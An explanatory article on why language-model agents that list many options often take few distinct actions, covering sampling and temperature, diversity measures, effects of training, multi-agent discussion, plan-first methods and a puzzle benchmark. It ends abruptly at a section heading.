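# Many options, one action: why breadth of candidates does not ensure distinct actions in language-model planning

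## How a language model gets from options to an action, and when two options count as different

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions that other software carries out, such as clicking a link on a web page, moving an object in a text-based game, or starting an experiment. Before acting, the model can write out many options, but a long list does not ensure that the agent will try many things. It can name ten options and take the same one in run after run, or work through several that amount to one attempt. How varied its actions are depends on how the model gets from text to an action. It also depends on when two options count as different, which is the harder question.

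### Sampling, traces and the agent loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampler draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can yield different responses.

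Temperature is the usual control on this randomness. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, a temperature of 2 turns them into roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and a temperature of 0.5 into 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Near zero, the sampler almost always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature makes rare good answers more likely, but it also makes nonsense more likely. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found that much of the probability leaving the top few tokens goes to invalid ones. They also report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

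Many models write a reasoning trace before they give an answer or an action. When such a model runs an agent, each response contains a thought and an action. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on agents that operate websites and desktop software, describes this process as a loop. The agent receives an observation, such as a screenshot, and the model writes a thought and an action. The software executes the action, the environment returns a new observation, and the loop repeats. The paper represents a run as a goal g followed by triples of observation, thought and action, written (o₁, t₁, a₁), (o₂, t₂, a₂) and so on.

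"Action" here means the command that the environment executes, not the text the model writes about it. *State-OPD* (2026), a study of training small agents with the help of larger ones, uses a parser to extract the command from the response and sends only that command to the environment. It proves that if two runs contain the same commands and observations, their reasoning traces carry no further information about the state of the environment. The proof assumes that responses affect the environment only through the command and that the observations record all feedback. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores used in the study, the prompt asks for reasoning inside one pair of tags and then exactly one command inside another. A trace that weighs twenty alternatives has the same effect on the simulated kitchen as one that weighs none if both end in the same command.

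### Producing candidates and choosing one

A candidate is an option, plan or complete response that could lead to an action, and breadth is the number of candidates. A model can produce several candidates in a single trace by listing options, each of which depends on the ones before it. It can also be run many times on the same prompt, in which case no run has access to the others and repeats are common. Or a search program can keep several partial plans as branches and extend them before choosing one. The same breadth has different results in these settings. Ten listed options usually lead to one command, while ten separate runs produce ten commands, which may all be the same. Ten branches last only as long as the search program keeps them.

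*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of language models listing a much wider range of options than they commit to. The study asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. Of the 750 responses, 132 offered a menu of several metaphors. With every comparison on every menu counted, the 750 responses had the variety of about 6.2 equally common comparisons. Among the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, the figure was 1.86, and 85.1 percent of them compared time to a river. Of the 37 different comparisons found across all the responses, 26 never appeared in a response that offered only one. Five of the models wrote most of the menus, so part of the drop in variety may reflect the different mix of models in the smaller group.

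A selection rule turns the candidates into one action. It can be a vote, a score, or the model's own choice at the end of its trace. In the system that Mei and colleagues built, the model proposes several actions, and a language model simulates a few steps of what would follow from each and ranks the simulated futures. The software then executes the top-ranked action. A model or program that scores candidates in this way is called an evaluator. However many candidates there are, each step produces one action by design. Action diversity, meaning how many different actions an agent takes and how evenly it distributes its choices among them, can therefore be seen only across repeated runs from the same state or across the steps of one run.

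Long before language models existed, the American psychologist J. P. Guilford made a similar distinction between divergent and convergent thinking. His divergent tests asked people to produce many answers. The tests he gave schoolchildren in *Relation of Divergent-Production Abilities to Verbal and Non-Verbal IQS* (Guilford, 1975) included listing unusual uses for familiar objects and suggesting titles for short stories. The score was the total number of acceptable responses, which is a measure of breadth. Ellis Paul Torrance, who built a widely known test on Guilford's work, scored the number of different categories of response separately from the total, a correction similar to one described below.

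The meaning of convergent thinking is less settled. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) describes it as narrowing several possibilities down to a single solution, which fits a selection rule well. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) defines it as producing one response that unifies several different stimuli. *Beyond two modes of thought* objects to the older practice of dividing tasks into those with one solution and those with many, because people often say that a creative problem needs both convergent and divergent thinking. In the final version of Guilford's model, as Comrey (1993) describes it in *Joy Paul Guilford*, evaluation is a separate operation from both divergent and convergent production, so a rule that scores candidates and then picks one combines evaluation with convergent production.

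For agents, divergence is best defined narrowly as producing candidates, and convergence as reducing them to one action. Neither term implies anything about machine minds. Tests designed for people often have poor external validity for language models, according to *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, so a high score on one is weak evidence about a model's abilities elsewhere. *Beyond One Path* (2026) points out that studies of divergent thinking in language models have judged the written output and left unexplored what happens when an agent acts, gets feedback and revises.

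### Twelve ways to open a gate

Two options can differ in wording, meaning, mechanism or effect on the environment. Suppose an agent in a text game is facing a stuck garden gate and has a crowbar, a spade, a plank, an oilcan and a tin of grease. Its trace lists twelve ways to get through.

| What the option means | Wordings in the trace | Mechanism family |
|---|---|---|
| Pry with the crowbar | "pry the gate with the crowbar"; "lever it open with the crowbar"; "force the gate using the crowbar" | leverage |
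| Pry with the spade | "wedge the spade in and push"; "use the spade as a lever" | leverage |
| Pry with the plank | "prise it open with the plank"; "lever the gate with the plank" | leverage |
| Oil the hinges | "oil the hinges"; "put some oil on the hinges"; "lubricate the hinges from the oilcan" | lubrication |
| Grease the latch | "grease the latch"; "rub grease into the latch" | lubrication |

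Twelve wordings express five different meanings, which fall into two mechanism families (groups of actions that work by the same principle). The agent then sends one command to the game, *pry gate with crowbar*.

How many different effects the options have depends on the situation as well as the list. If damp has swollen the wood, the crowbar and the spade may both open the gate, and the choice between them does not matter. If a bolt on the far side holds it shut, all five meanings leave the agent where it was. Options that look alike on every other level can also differ in effect. "Push the gate" and "pull the gate" differ by one word and rely on the same plain force, yet only one of them works on a gate that opens only inward. The levels therefore do not get steadily coarser.

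If prying with the crowbar fails, prying with the spade is a new command, but it changes only the tool. If the hinge is rusted, the agent learns more by trying the oil. Changing mechanism after a failure is also different from varying actions across runs. An agent that always starts with the crowbar and then turns to oil shows no variety across runs, yet it changes mechanism promptly after a failure. Another agent might start with the crowbar in half its runs and the oil in the other half, but repeat its first action until time runs out. The second agent would look more varied in a count of first actions, even though it would be worse at opening the gate.

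### Counting actions and weighing them

The simplest measure is a count of distinct parsed actions. *State-OPD* used one on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in ALFWorld. At each state the model reached, the experimenters collected sixteen responses, extracted the commands, and counted how many were different, ignoring stray spaces and capitalization. When they kept the original reasoning trace and regenerated only the command after it, 88.5 percent of the 1,615 states yielded just one command. The share fell to 44.3 percent when they regenerated the trace as well, so much of the variety at a given state evidently comes from the trace. At some of the single-command states there was presumably only one sensible thing to do, and the count does not distinguish these from states where the model overlooked a good alternative.

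A count also gives a rare action the same weight as a common one. Suppose sixteen runs at the gate split as follows: twelve with the crowbar, two with the spade, one with oil on the hinges and one with grease on the latch. Four actions occur, but nobody watching would describe the agent as dividing its efforts among four. Shannon entropy takes the shares into account. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

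H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With shares of 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625, H is about 0.82. The effective number of actions, exp(H), is the number of equally common actions that would have the same entropy. Here it is about 2.3. If the runs were split evenly, with four for each action, it would be exactly 4.

The result depends on how finely one groups the runs. If the same sixteen runs are grouped by mechanism, fourteen use leverage and two use lubrication, and the effective number drops to about 1.5. Both figures are correct, and a study that gives only one should make clear what it counted as an action.

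Schaeffer and colleagues point out that an effective number near two can come from two options of similar share or from one dominant option with a tail of rare ones. An agent that used the crowbar eight times and the oilcan eight times would score 2.0, below the 2.3 of the agent that used the crowbar in three runs out of four. Reporting the share of the most common action alongside the effective number distinguishes the two cases. Small samples also tend to understate variety, because they often miss rare actions. An action with a 2 percent chance of occurring in each run is missing from sixteen runs about 72 percent of the time. Comparisons between agents therefore need equal numbers of runs.

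Variety among useless options is worth little, so the definition in Banayeeanzade and colleagues measures variety only among valid responses. They first measure validity, the total probability that a model gives to valid responses. Then they take the distribution over the valid responses alone, compute its effective number, and divide by the number of valid responses that exist. If the five meanings in the table are the valid ones, the sixteen runs score about 2.3 out of 5, or 0.46. The definition assumes that all valid responses are equally good. This is reasonable for naming a random city but doubtful at the gate, where the crowbar may simply be the best tool, in which case the low score doesn't indicate a fault in the agent.

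Action coverage is the share of the available actions that an agent has tried at least once. The sixteen runs cover four of the five actions, or 80 percent, no matter how unevenly the runs are split among those four. This measure suits exploration, where the aim is to learn what each action does and one trial may be enough. It requires a list of the available actions, and the result depends on how finely the list divides them. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, Mei and colleagues give their agent twelve types of action, such as click, type, scroll and go back. An agent that clicks forty different links has used one of the twelve types but issued forty different commands. Agents that do machine-learning research have no fixed list of actions, so studies of them need other measures of exploration.

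### Why a text score can miss what the environment receives

Researchers who study variety in ordinary text often use embeddings instead of parsing. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects are close together. Researchers then use the average distance between the embeddings of several responses as a diversity score. Computing this score takes little compute, works for any kind of text, and requires no list of valid answers.

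For an agent, the difficulty is that most of the text never reaches the environment. At the ALFWorld states where freshly written traces all led to one command, sixteen traces drawn at a temperature of 1 will rarely match word for word. An embedding score over the complete responses would therefore register some distance between them, even though the simulator would receive the same command each time. *State-OPD* did not compute embeddings, so the size of that distance is unknown, but any distance would overstate the variety of actions.

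Restricting the score to the proposed commands helps only in part, because two clicks a few pixels apart are different commands that hit the same button. Mei and colleagues' system runs a resource-intensive simulation whenever the agent has several candidates to compare, so it first prompts the model to judge whether the candidates differ meaningfully. Small shifts in coordinates do not count, and neither does reordering independent steps, such as filling in the email field before the name field. Candidates count as different if they follow different strategies, such as using the search bar instead of browsing the category links, or if they act on different page elements that lead to different outcomes.

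With three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the test removed between 31.5 and 38.1 percent of the simulation triggers as duplicates. In each case, the same model generated the candidates and classified them as duplicates, even though the generation prompt included instructions to produce diverse candidates and avoid minor variants of the same attempt.

That judgment is a prediction about the environment, and it can be wrong. Two different buttons may open the same page, and a click that shifts by a few pixels may hit a neighboring button and delete a file. An agent can confirm an action's effect only by executing it, which is impractical for every candidate. The deduplication test therefore compares candidates by meaning and mechanism, and includes a guess about their effects. This still captures the differences that matter much better than measuring the distance between texts.

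The choice of measure can change whether two responses count as different. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the responses of 18 models to the same open-ended prompts on 25 measures, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Two responses by one model to one prompt were only 0.101 apart in embedding distance, while randomly paired responses were 0.895 apart. On BLEU, which compares overlapping strings of words, the distances were 0.837 and 0.992. A model's responses to the same prompt were therefore very similar by embedding but shared little wording.

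Qiu and colleagues had people rate the similarity of 90 pairs of responses to see which measures match human perception. Comparing embeddings of whole responses gave a correlation of 0.417 with people's judgments of meaning. Matching the responses sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation to 0.606. Between 2024 and 2026, the whole-response embedding distance between different models shrank by 10.0 percent while the sentence-level distance grew by 9.6 percent, so the same responses could support the conclusion that models were converging or that they were drifting apart.

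An embedding can also score different ideas as similar. Schaeffer and colleagues collected pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, the threshold that an earlier study took as a sign of convergence. Answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, and both raise the score. Two plans for the gate, one to pry it open and one to oil it, would share nearly all the features that an embedding detects well.

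Even so, models do repeat themselves. The earlier study's pairs exceeded the 0.8 threshold two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found repetition within single models in three embedding spaces and with a word-based measure that uses no embedding. In the work of Qiu and colleagues, 22 of the 25 measures of distance within a model changed significantly over the two years, and 17 of those fell, so by most of these measures models repeat themselves more than they used to. However, all of these are measurements of prose, and an agent's variety has to be counted in the commands it issues.

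### When varied action is worth having

Exploration is the clearest case. An agent in an unfamiliar environment learns what an action does by taking it, so if it sticks to its first preference, it may never discover that the preference was mistaken.

Recovery from failure is another. ALFWorld answers an invalid command with "Nothing happens", and some agents respond by sending the command again. *State-OPD* compared its own training method with a standard one. A single fruitless retry was about equally common under both, at 8.67 and 7.63 percent of failed actions. With the standard method, however, 4.29 percent of failures led to at least eight further identical ones, against 0.07 percent with the new method. One retry can be reasonable, at least where the environment is unreliable, but eight waste turns, and the agent has only thirty. The agent with the new training also completed more tasks,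 44.55 percent against 32.42, but the training changed other habits too, so avoiding loops cannot account for the whole improvement.

Variety also helps when an agent gets several attempts at a hard problem and there is a way to recognize a success. In this setting, researchers measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, five independent attempts have about a 67 percent chance of producing at least one success, but if all five repeat the same choice, the chance stays at 20 percent.

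In much ordinary work, by contrast, only one action is right. An agent holding the key to the lock in front of it gains nothing from a second idea, and when an action is hard to undo, such as sending a payment, trying something different for its own sake can do damage. Mei and colleagues account for this in the adaptive version of their system, which they prompt to propose a single action when progress is on track and the next step is clear, and several only when it is stuck or an earlier action has failed. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Compared with the full version, which compares candidates at every step, the adaptive version considered several actions less than a third as often and read less than half as many tokens. Its success rate was 66.37 percent, against 67.84 percent for the full version.

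## Why sampled candidates resemble one another

Running a model twenty times produces twenty candidates, but there may be only two or three kinds among them. Suppose a model facing the stuck gate proposes some form of leverage with probability 0.90, and ten other mechanism families have a probability of 0.01 each. A family with probability p is missing from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected number of families that appear is

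E = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

With twenty draws, leverage contributes almost exactly 1 to this sum. Each of the ten rare families contributes 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18, for a total of 1.8. Twenty draws therefore include about 2.8 of the eleven families on average, and about one batch in eight contains only leverage. If the eleven families were equally likely, twenty draws would include an average of 9.4 of them.

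More draws add families, but slowly. A hundred draws yield 7.3 of the eleven families on average, and getting all eleven takes about 293 draws, of which about 260 are ways of prying the gate open. The shortage comes entirely from the families' uneven probabilities, since every family was available from the start.

### How far real models repeat themselves and one another

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of this kind of repetition. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and selected 100 for testing. The study covers more than 70 models and describes 25 in detail. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each request from each model, at a temperature of 1, and averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of responses for each model and request. The average was above 0.8 in 79 percent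 of cases, whereas randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Responses from different models also resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social-media page about success and wealth. Combining several models may therefore add less variety than one would expect from the number of models.

Schaeffer and colleagues make the strongest published objection. They found that different ideas often pass the 0.8 threshold, which weakens any count based on it. They add that Jiang and colleagues collected no human responses to the same requests, so there is no way to tell how similar fifty people's answers would have been. They also dispute the study's most prominent example, a plot in which metaphors about time form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues shared 2,150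 responses from 43 models with them, of which 90.2 percent used the river and 3.3 percent used weaving, which was not the second most common comparison. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that the responses are concentrated, but they argue that the distribution has one dominant answer and a long tail of rare ones, much as in the gate example. If the alternatives already turn up occasionally, a better prompt may bring out more of them without retraining. They report that prompting does raise measured diversity. They quote *Artificial Hivemind* as concluding that solutions are needed in training, although a more softly worded version of that paper calls training one component of a broader approach.

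*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the dispute over embeddings by asking for single words and counting exact matches. It put 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, normally eight times each. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of the total. When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". The exceptions were alike too, with mustard making up 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup.

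Parikh compared the models with people on 20 categories. The most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers on average and 36 percent of people's first answers. The human data come mainly from American undergraduates around 2004, who were listing as many examples as they could, so their task differed from the models'. Naming a tree is also far simpler than planning. Still, the census shows that the concentration is not just a side effect of measuring similarity with embeddings.

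### What training does to the probabilities

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to be a useful assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training raises the probability of responses that people or an automated judge preferred, and reinforcement learning does the same for responses that earn a high reward.

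The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives one reason to expect concentration. A common version maximizes the reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible distribution over responses y is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model's distribution and r is the reward. Suppose two plans are equally likely at first, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and β is 0.05. The first plan becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the second and ends up with 98 percent of the probability. If the rewards are equal, the formula preserves the original ratio, so a plan that started out 90 times as likely as its rival remains 90 times as likely. Among the work that Parikh cites is a proof by GX-Chen and colleagues that common settings of this method aim at a distribution with a single peak.

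In practice, much of the concentration seems to come earlier. Parikh tested open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer in the census was 23 percent for the base model, 54 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 58 percent after preference training and 57 percent after reinforcement learning. In Tülu 3 8B, a smaller model, the last two stages moved the answers slightly away from the common ones. A study by Mingyi Liu, which Parikh cites, used a different measure and attributes the loss of variety to preference training, so the evidence does not yet point to a single stage.

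Some of the jump at supervised fine-tuning reflects the model learning to answer questions at all. To separate this effect from changes in preference, Parikh looked at the probabilities OLMo gave to a few leading answers in each category. The base model already ranked the census favorite first in 68 percent of categories. Fine-tuning left that figure unchanged but raised the favorite's share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58. In this model at least, training strengthened a preference that the base model already had.

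Written reasoning can add to the effect. Of the 25 models in which Parikh could turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

### Why raising the temperature recovers so little

Raising the temperature is an unreliable way to sample the other ten families at the gate, because it also makes nonsense tokens more likely, and there are thousands of those. Suppose the favorite token has a probability of 0.90, five valid alternatives have 0.01 each, and 5,000 invalid tokens share the remaining 0.05. At a temperature of 1.5, the combined probability of the valid alternatives rises from 5 percent to about 7 percent, while that of the invalid tokens rises from 5 percent to 67 percent. At a temperature of 2, the valid alternatives fall to 3 percent, below their original 5 percent.

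Banayeeanzade and colleagues trace the problem to two faults in the models' probabilities. The first is a failure of what they call order calibration, meaning that valid tokens do not reliably rank above invalid ones. Many samplers cut off the low end of the ranked list to remove nonsense. When valid and invalid tokens are mixed together in the ranking, no cutoff can remove all the invalid ones without also losing some valid ones.

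The researchers tested each possible next token by appending it to a partly written response and letting the model finish the text with its most probable words. Another language model then judged whether the result was valid. In a story-writing task with Qwen3.5-35B, they lowered the cutoff for keeping tokens as far as the 80,000th most probable. The share of kept tokens that were valid fell sharply near the top of the list, but more valid tokens still appeared far below. This trade-off between including valid tokens and excluding invalid ones grew worse over the second and third tokens. Across nine model sizes from three families, larger models did only slightly better.

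Small losses at each token compound over a sequence. If a cutoff keeps 80 percent of the valid continuations at each of twenty positions, only about 1 percent of the valid sequences remain reachable.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues built a filter that sampled only from tokens already judged valid, to see what the cutoffs lose. They applied it to only the first two tokens of each response and compared it with standard samplers, each tuned to maximize variety while keeping at least 80 percent validity. Embedding diversity was 0.40 with the filter and 0.33 with the best standard method. The results varied widely from case to case, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the gain suggests that good alternatives exist and that ordinary sampling rarely reaches them.

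The second fault is poor shape calibration, meaning that too much probability falls on the first few valid tokens even when the ranking is perfect. For example, suppose a position has two valid tokens and the probabilities fall by a constant ratio from each rank to the next. Keeping the third, invalid token very unlikely requires a steep fall, which puts nearly all the probability on the first token, so the second is rarely sampled. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this for temperature sampling. As validity approaches 100 percent, diversity is at most about (1/2)ᵐ, where m is the number of positions with more than one valid token. With ten such positions, the model effectively uses less than a thousandth of the valid sequences. The proof assumes a fixed length and regularly falling probabilities, which real text only approximates.

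The two faults, poor ranking and a misplaced cutoff, can occur separately. When Llama-3.1-8B had to name a random US state, setting the cutoff using only the number of valid tokens achieved full validity and full diversity. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and the ordinary cutoffs had failed because they were in the wrong place. The same method was not enough when the model had to produce random numbers.

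Results from other studies fit this account. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, a sampler that drops tokens far less likely than the top one, and 61.2 percent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this may only show that min-p does not increase diversity, which would leave other methods untested. The temperature setting may also have no effect. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should remove nearly all randomness, 47 of the 105 model services returned answers as varied as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onward.

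### Separate sessions or one list

How candidates are requested can affect their diversity more than the temperature does. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared ideas for products that college students might buy for under $50. The human ideas came from a 2021 business-school course. The researchers scored each pool's diversity as one minus the average embedding similarity between its ideas.

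| Source of the ideas | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o, with a random persona in each session | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, in batches of 100 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, in batches of 100 at temperature 0 | 0.618 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

Asking for one idea per session sharply reduced diversity. Ideas listed in one batch at temperature 0 were still much more varied than ideas from separate sessions, so listing ideas together increased variety more than random sampling did.

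A list helps because each new item depends on the items before it. In the gate example, five independent draws cover about 1.5 families on average, while a list of five options that never repeated a family would cover five. In practice, a list falls between these figures because a model can avoid repeating a phrase and still propose another tool to pry with. Some lists get stuck on one idea. OpenAI's o3-mini, also working in batches, kept returning to desk organizers and scored only 0.495.

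The gap between sessions and batches might have come from the wording of the prompts, but a controlled study by Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026), *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, found a difference in the same direction. They wrote 300 open-ended questions with the help of GPT-5, such as what would happen if people could read minds. For each question, a model first proposed between 2 and 16 perspectives, such as ethical or political ones. All three versions of the experiment then used the same perspectives and produced one answer for each. In the single-agent version, one call wrote all the answers as a list. In the parallel version, separate calls each wrote one answer without seeing the others. In the serial version, separate calls ran one after another, each with the earlier answers in its prompt.

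With all three models tested, the single list was the most varied and the parallel answers were the least. Parallel answers became markedly more varied in the second round, when each call could draw on the first round's output. Dividing a fixed number of answers among more agents generally reduced diversity. With 16 perspectives, the parallel version cost about 8.5 times as much as the single list, and the serial version about 12 times as much.

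Lack of access to earlier answers explains why the parallel version came last, but not why a single list beat the serial version, which also had that access. Cui and colleagues hypothesize that models have learned from human writing that the items on a list should differ. The list did not appear to make the answers less sound. GPT-4o flagged only 74 of about 210,000 answers for logical errors, most of them from the parallel version.

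Terwiesch and colleagues also tested ways to vary the starting point. Random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, brought GPT-4o close to the students' score. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet barely helped, which suggests that the variation has to be relevant to the task. Telling the model twice to make each idea bolder reduced the score to 0.575, partly because many of the products became scented. Asking for something unusual can simply replace one common answer with another. In an earlier round of the census, Parikh found that a request for an unusual fruit produced durian 44 percent of the time.

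Pooling ideas from four companies' models gave a score of 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the students' score. However, the best model in the pool scored 0.756 alone, so pooling added little beyond choosing that model. Increasing the number of GPT-4o ideas tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, reduced the average distance from a student's idea to its nearest match by only about an eighth.

The original GPT-4's ideas were less varied than students' ideas, but they were not worse. When potential buyers rated 200 ideas from each, 35 of the top 40 came from GPT-4. A narrow set of candidates does the most harm when the approach they share fails.

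### When agents discuss their ideas

Earlier answers may help a model avoid repetition, so discussion among several agents might produce even more varied ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this with research proposals in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. In each session, several agents discussed a topic and then combined the discussion into one proposal. The researchers ran 50 sessions on each of 20 topics for every arrangement of agents. To measure how much the proposals differed, they used the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct items based on embeddings.

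Groups of agents playing early-career researchers with no leader scored highest for variety, at 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields scored lowest, at 4.65, and groups led by a senior expert scored about as low. Assigned expertise alone does not explain the difference, because senior personas produced more variety than junior ones when there was no hierarchy. A language model acting as judge rated the expert groups' proposals higher for quality, though, at 8.50 against 7.88 out of 10.

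Increasing the group from three agents to seven added little. The score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups preserved more variety when agents wrote down their own ideas beforehand, so that the discussion started from a more varied set. Splitting into subgroups also preserved more variety, and the agents continued to criticize one another's ideas for longer.

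These results are compatible with those of Cui and colleagues, in whose study each answer was added to a list and had to take a different perspective, so earlier answers showed what to avoid. In the discussions, the agents had to produce one proposal together, and earlier contributions became something to agree with. Ideas within a session spread out somewhat as the discussion went on, but the sessions had no access to one another's proposals, so nothing prevented fifty sessions from producing similar ones. An agent that draws up a new list in every run has the same problem, since each list can be varied even though all the lists resemble one another.

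### Planning in words before writing programs

*Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to computer programs. If a model misunderstands a programming problem, its next hundred programs are likely to repeat the mistake with different variable names. The paper's method, PlanSearch, therefore varies the idea for a solution before the model writes any code.

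PlanSearch prompts the model for short observations about the problem, such as a property of the input that might permit a shortcut. It forms small combinations of these observations and asks for more observations based on each combination. From each resulting set, the model writes a solution in plain language, then a second that assumes the first is wrong. It turns every solution into pseudocode and then into a program. The programs start from different sets of observations, though two can still fail in the same way.

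On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.4 percent of problems with a single attempt. At least one program was correct for 60.6 percent of problems with 200 ordinary samples, and for 77.0 percent with 200 PlanSearch candidates. These percentages measure coverage, so they do not account for the difficulty of picking out the correct program. Current models are far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the comparison is mainly useful as evidence that varying the plan can achieve more than sampling extra programs.

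Later work has applied the same principle outside programming. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, build on SimpleStrat, a 2025 method in which a model divides up the possible answers before sampling any. In their version, a model names five broad directions for a task in one planning call, and the system then generates 30 candidates in each direction in parallel. They tested it on stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

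The simplest alternative was to tell the model to make its response stand out from others it might give. This raised the average embedding distance by 0.04 to 0.06 and used about 10 percent more tokens. Combined with the five directions, it raised the distance by 0.17 for GPT-5.4, 0.25 for Claude and 0.13 for Gemini. Showing the model some of its earlier responses and asking for something different worked about as well for GPT-5.4, but it used 3.7 times as many tokens as plain sampling, compared with 1.6 times for the planned directions. When every call received the same three earlier responses to avoid, the new responses differed from those three but covered less of the range of possible ideas.

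Naming directions first therefore provides much of the benefit of seeing earlier candidates and still lets the calls run in parallel. But it makes the whole batch depend on a single plan. If the planning call for the gate names five ways of applying force, the 150 candidates may not include oiling the hinges.

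## Alternatives that are named but not acted on

An agent trying to open a stuck gate may list "oil the hinges" as an option and still spend the whole session prying. In that case, the list was broad enough, but the variety was lost between writing the list and issuing commands. To study this, researchers need an environment where several different approaches work, and a record of both what the agent wrote and what it did.

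### Escape rooms with four ways out

*Beyond One Path* introduced such an environment, a set of ten text-based puzzles called MUTATE. The agent moves between locations, examines objects, collects and combines tools, uses them on objects, and types in codes. To deal with a beehive in one puzzle, it can put on protective clothing and remove the nest, calm the bees with newspaper smoke, restore a phone number on a flyer and call experts, or lure the swarm to a tree in the garden. Six puzzles have one phase and four have two. The researchers wrote every puzzle by hand and aimed for four solutions per phase, each using a different mechanism. Object descriptions give physical state and never hint at the intended solution.

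Each agent gets four attempts at a puzzle. Later prompts include an instruction not to reuse earlier solutions, so an agent that starts with the newspaper smoke has to find something else the second time. The main score is the number of different solutions found, out of 56. A language model also rates the originality of individual actions, meaning how far they depart from an object's usual use.

| Agent | Solutions found | Share of 56 | Originality |
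|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of four) | 44.75 | 79.9% | not scored |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 53.6% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 48.2% | 2.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 44.6% | 2.53 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 39.3% | 2.76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 23.2% | 2.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9 | 16.1% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7 | 12.5% | 2.60 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 12.5% | 2.28 |

The best model found about two of the four solutions in a typical phase, and people found about three. The human figure comes from only four graduate students from the researchers' own lab and neighboring groups, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The models' scores are steadier. The original runs always used the most probable token, but three further runs at a temperature of 0.7 averaged 50.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.0 percent for GPT-5.4.

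Original actions did not reliably lead to more solutions. Qwen3-30B scored higher for originality than Claude Haiku 4.5 but found only 7 solutions, while Haiku found 25. Some of this mismatch may be noise, because the judge agreed only moderately with people about originality. On 296 actions that two annotators also scored, the correlation between the judge's scores and theirs was 0.41 for originality, 0.62 for how fully a thought explained its mechanism, and 0.64 for how well it justified the action. The solution counts are stronger evidence because they do not depend on the judge.

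The researchers describe two failures that occurred in every model. In one, the agent meets an obstacle and switches tools but keeps the same mechanism. In the other, it builds the right tool but applies it to the most obvious target. In the beehive puzzle, for example, the agent could easily use the floral lure on the hive, which it has been told to deal with, when the lure belongs at the garden tree.

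### A long list at a rusty gate

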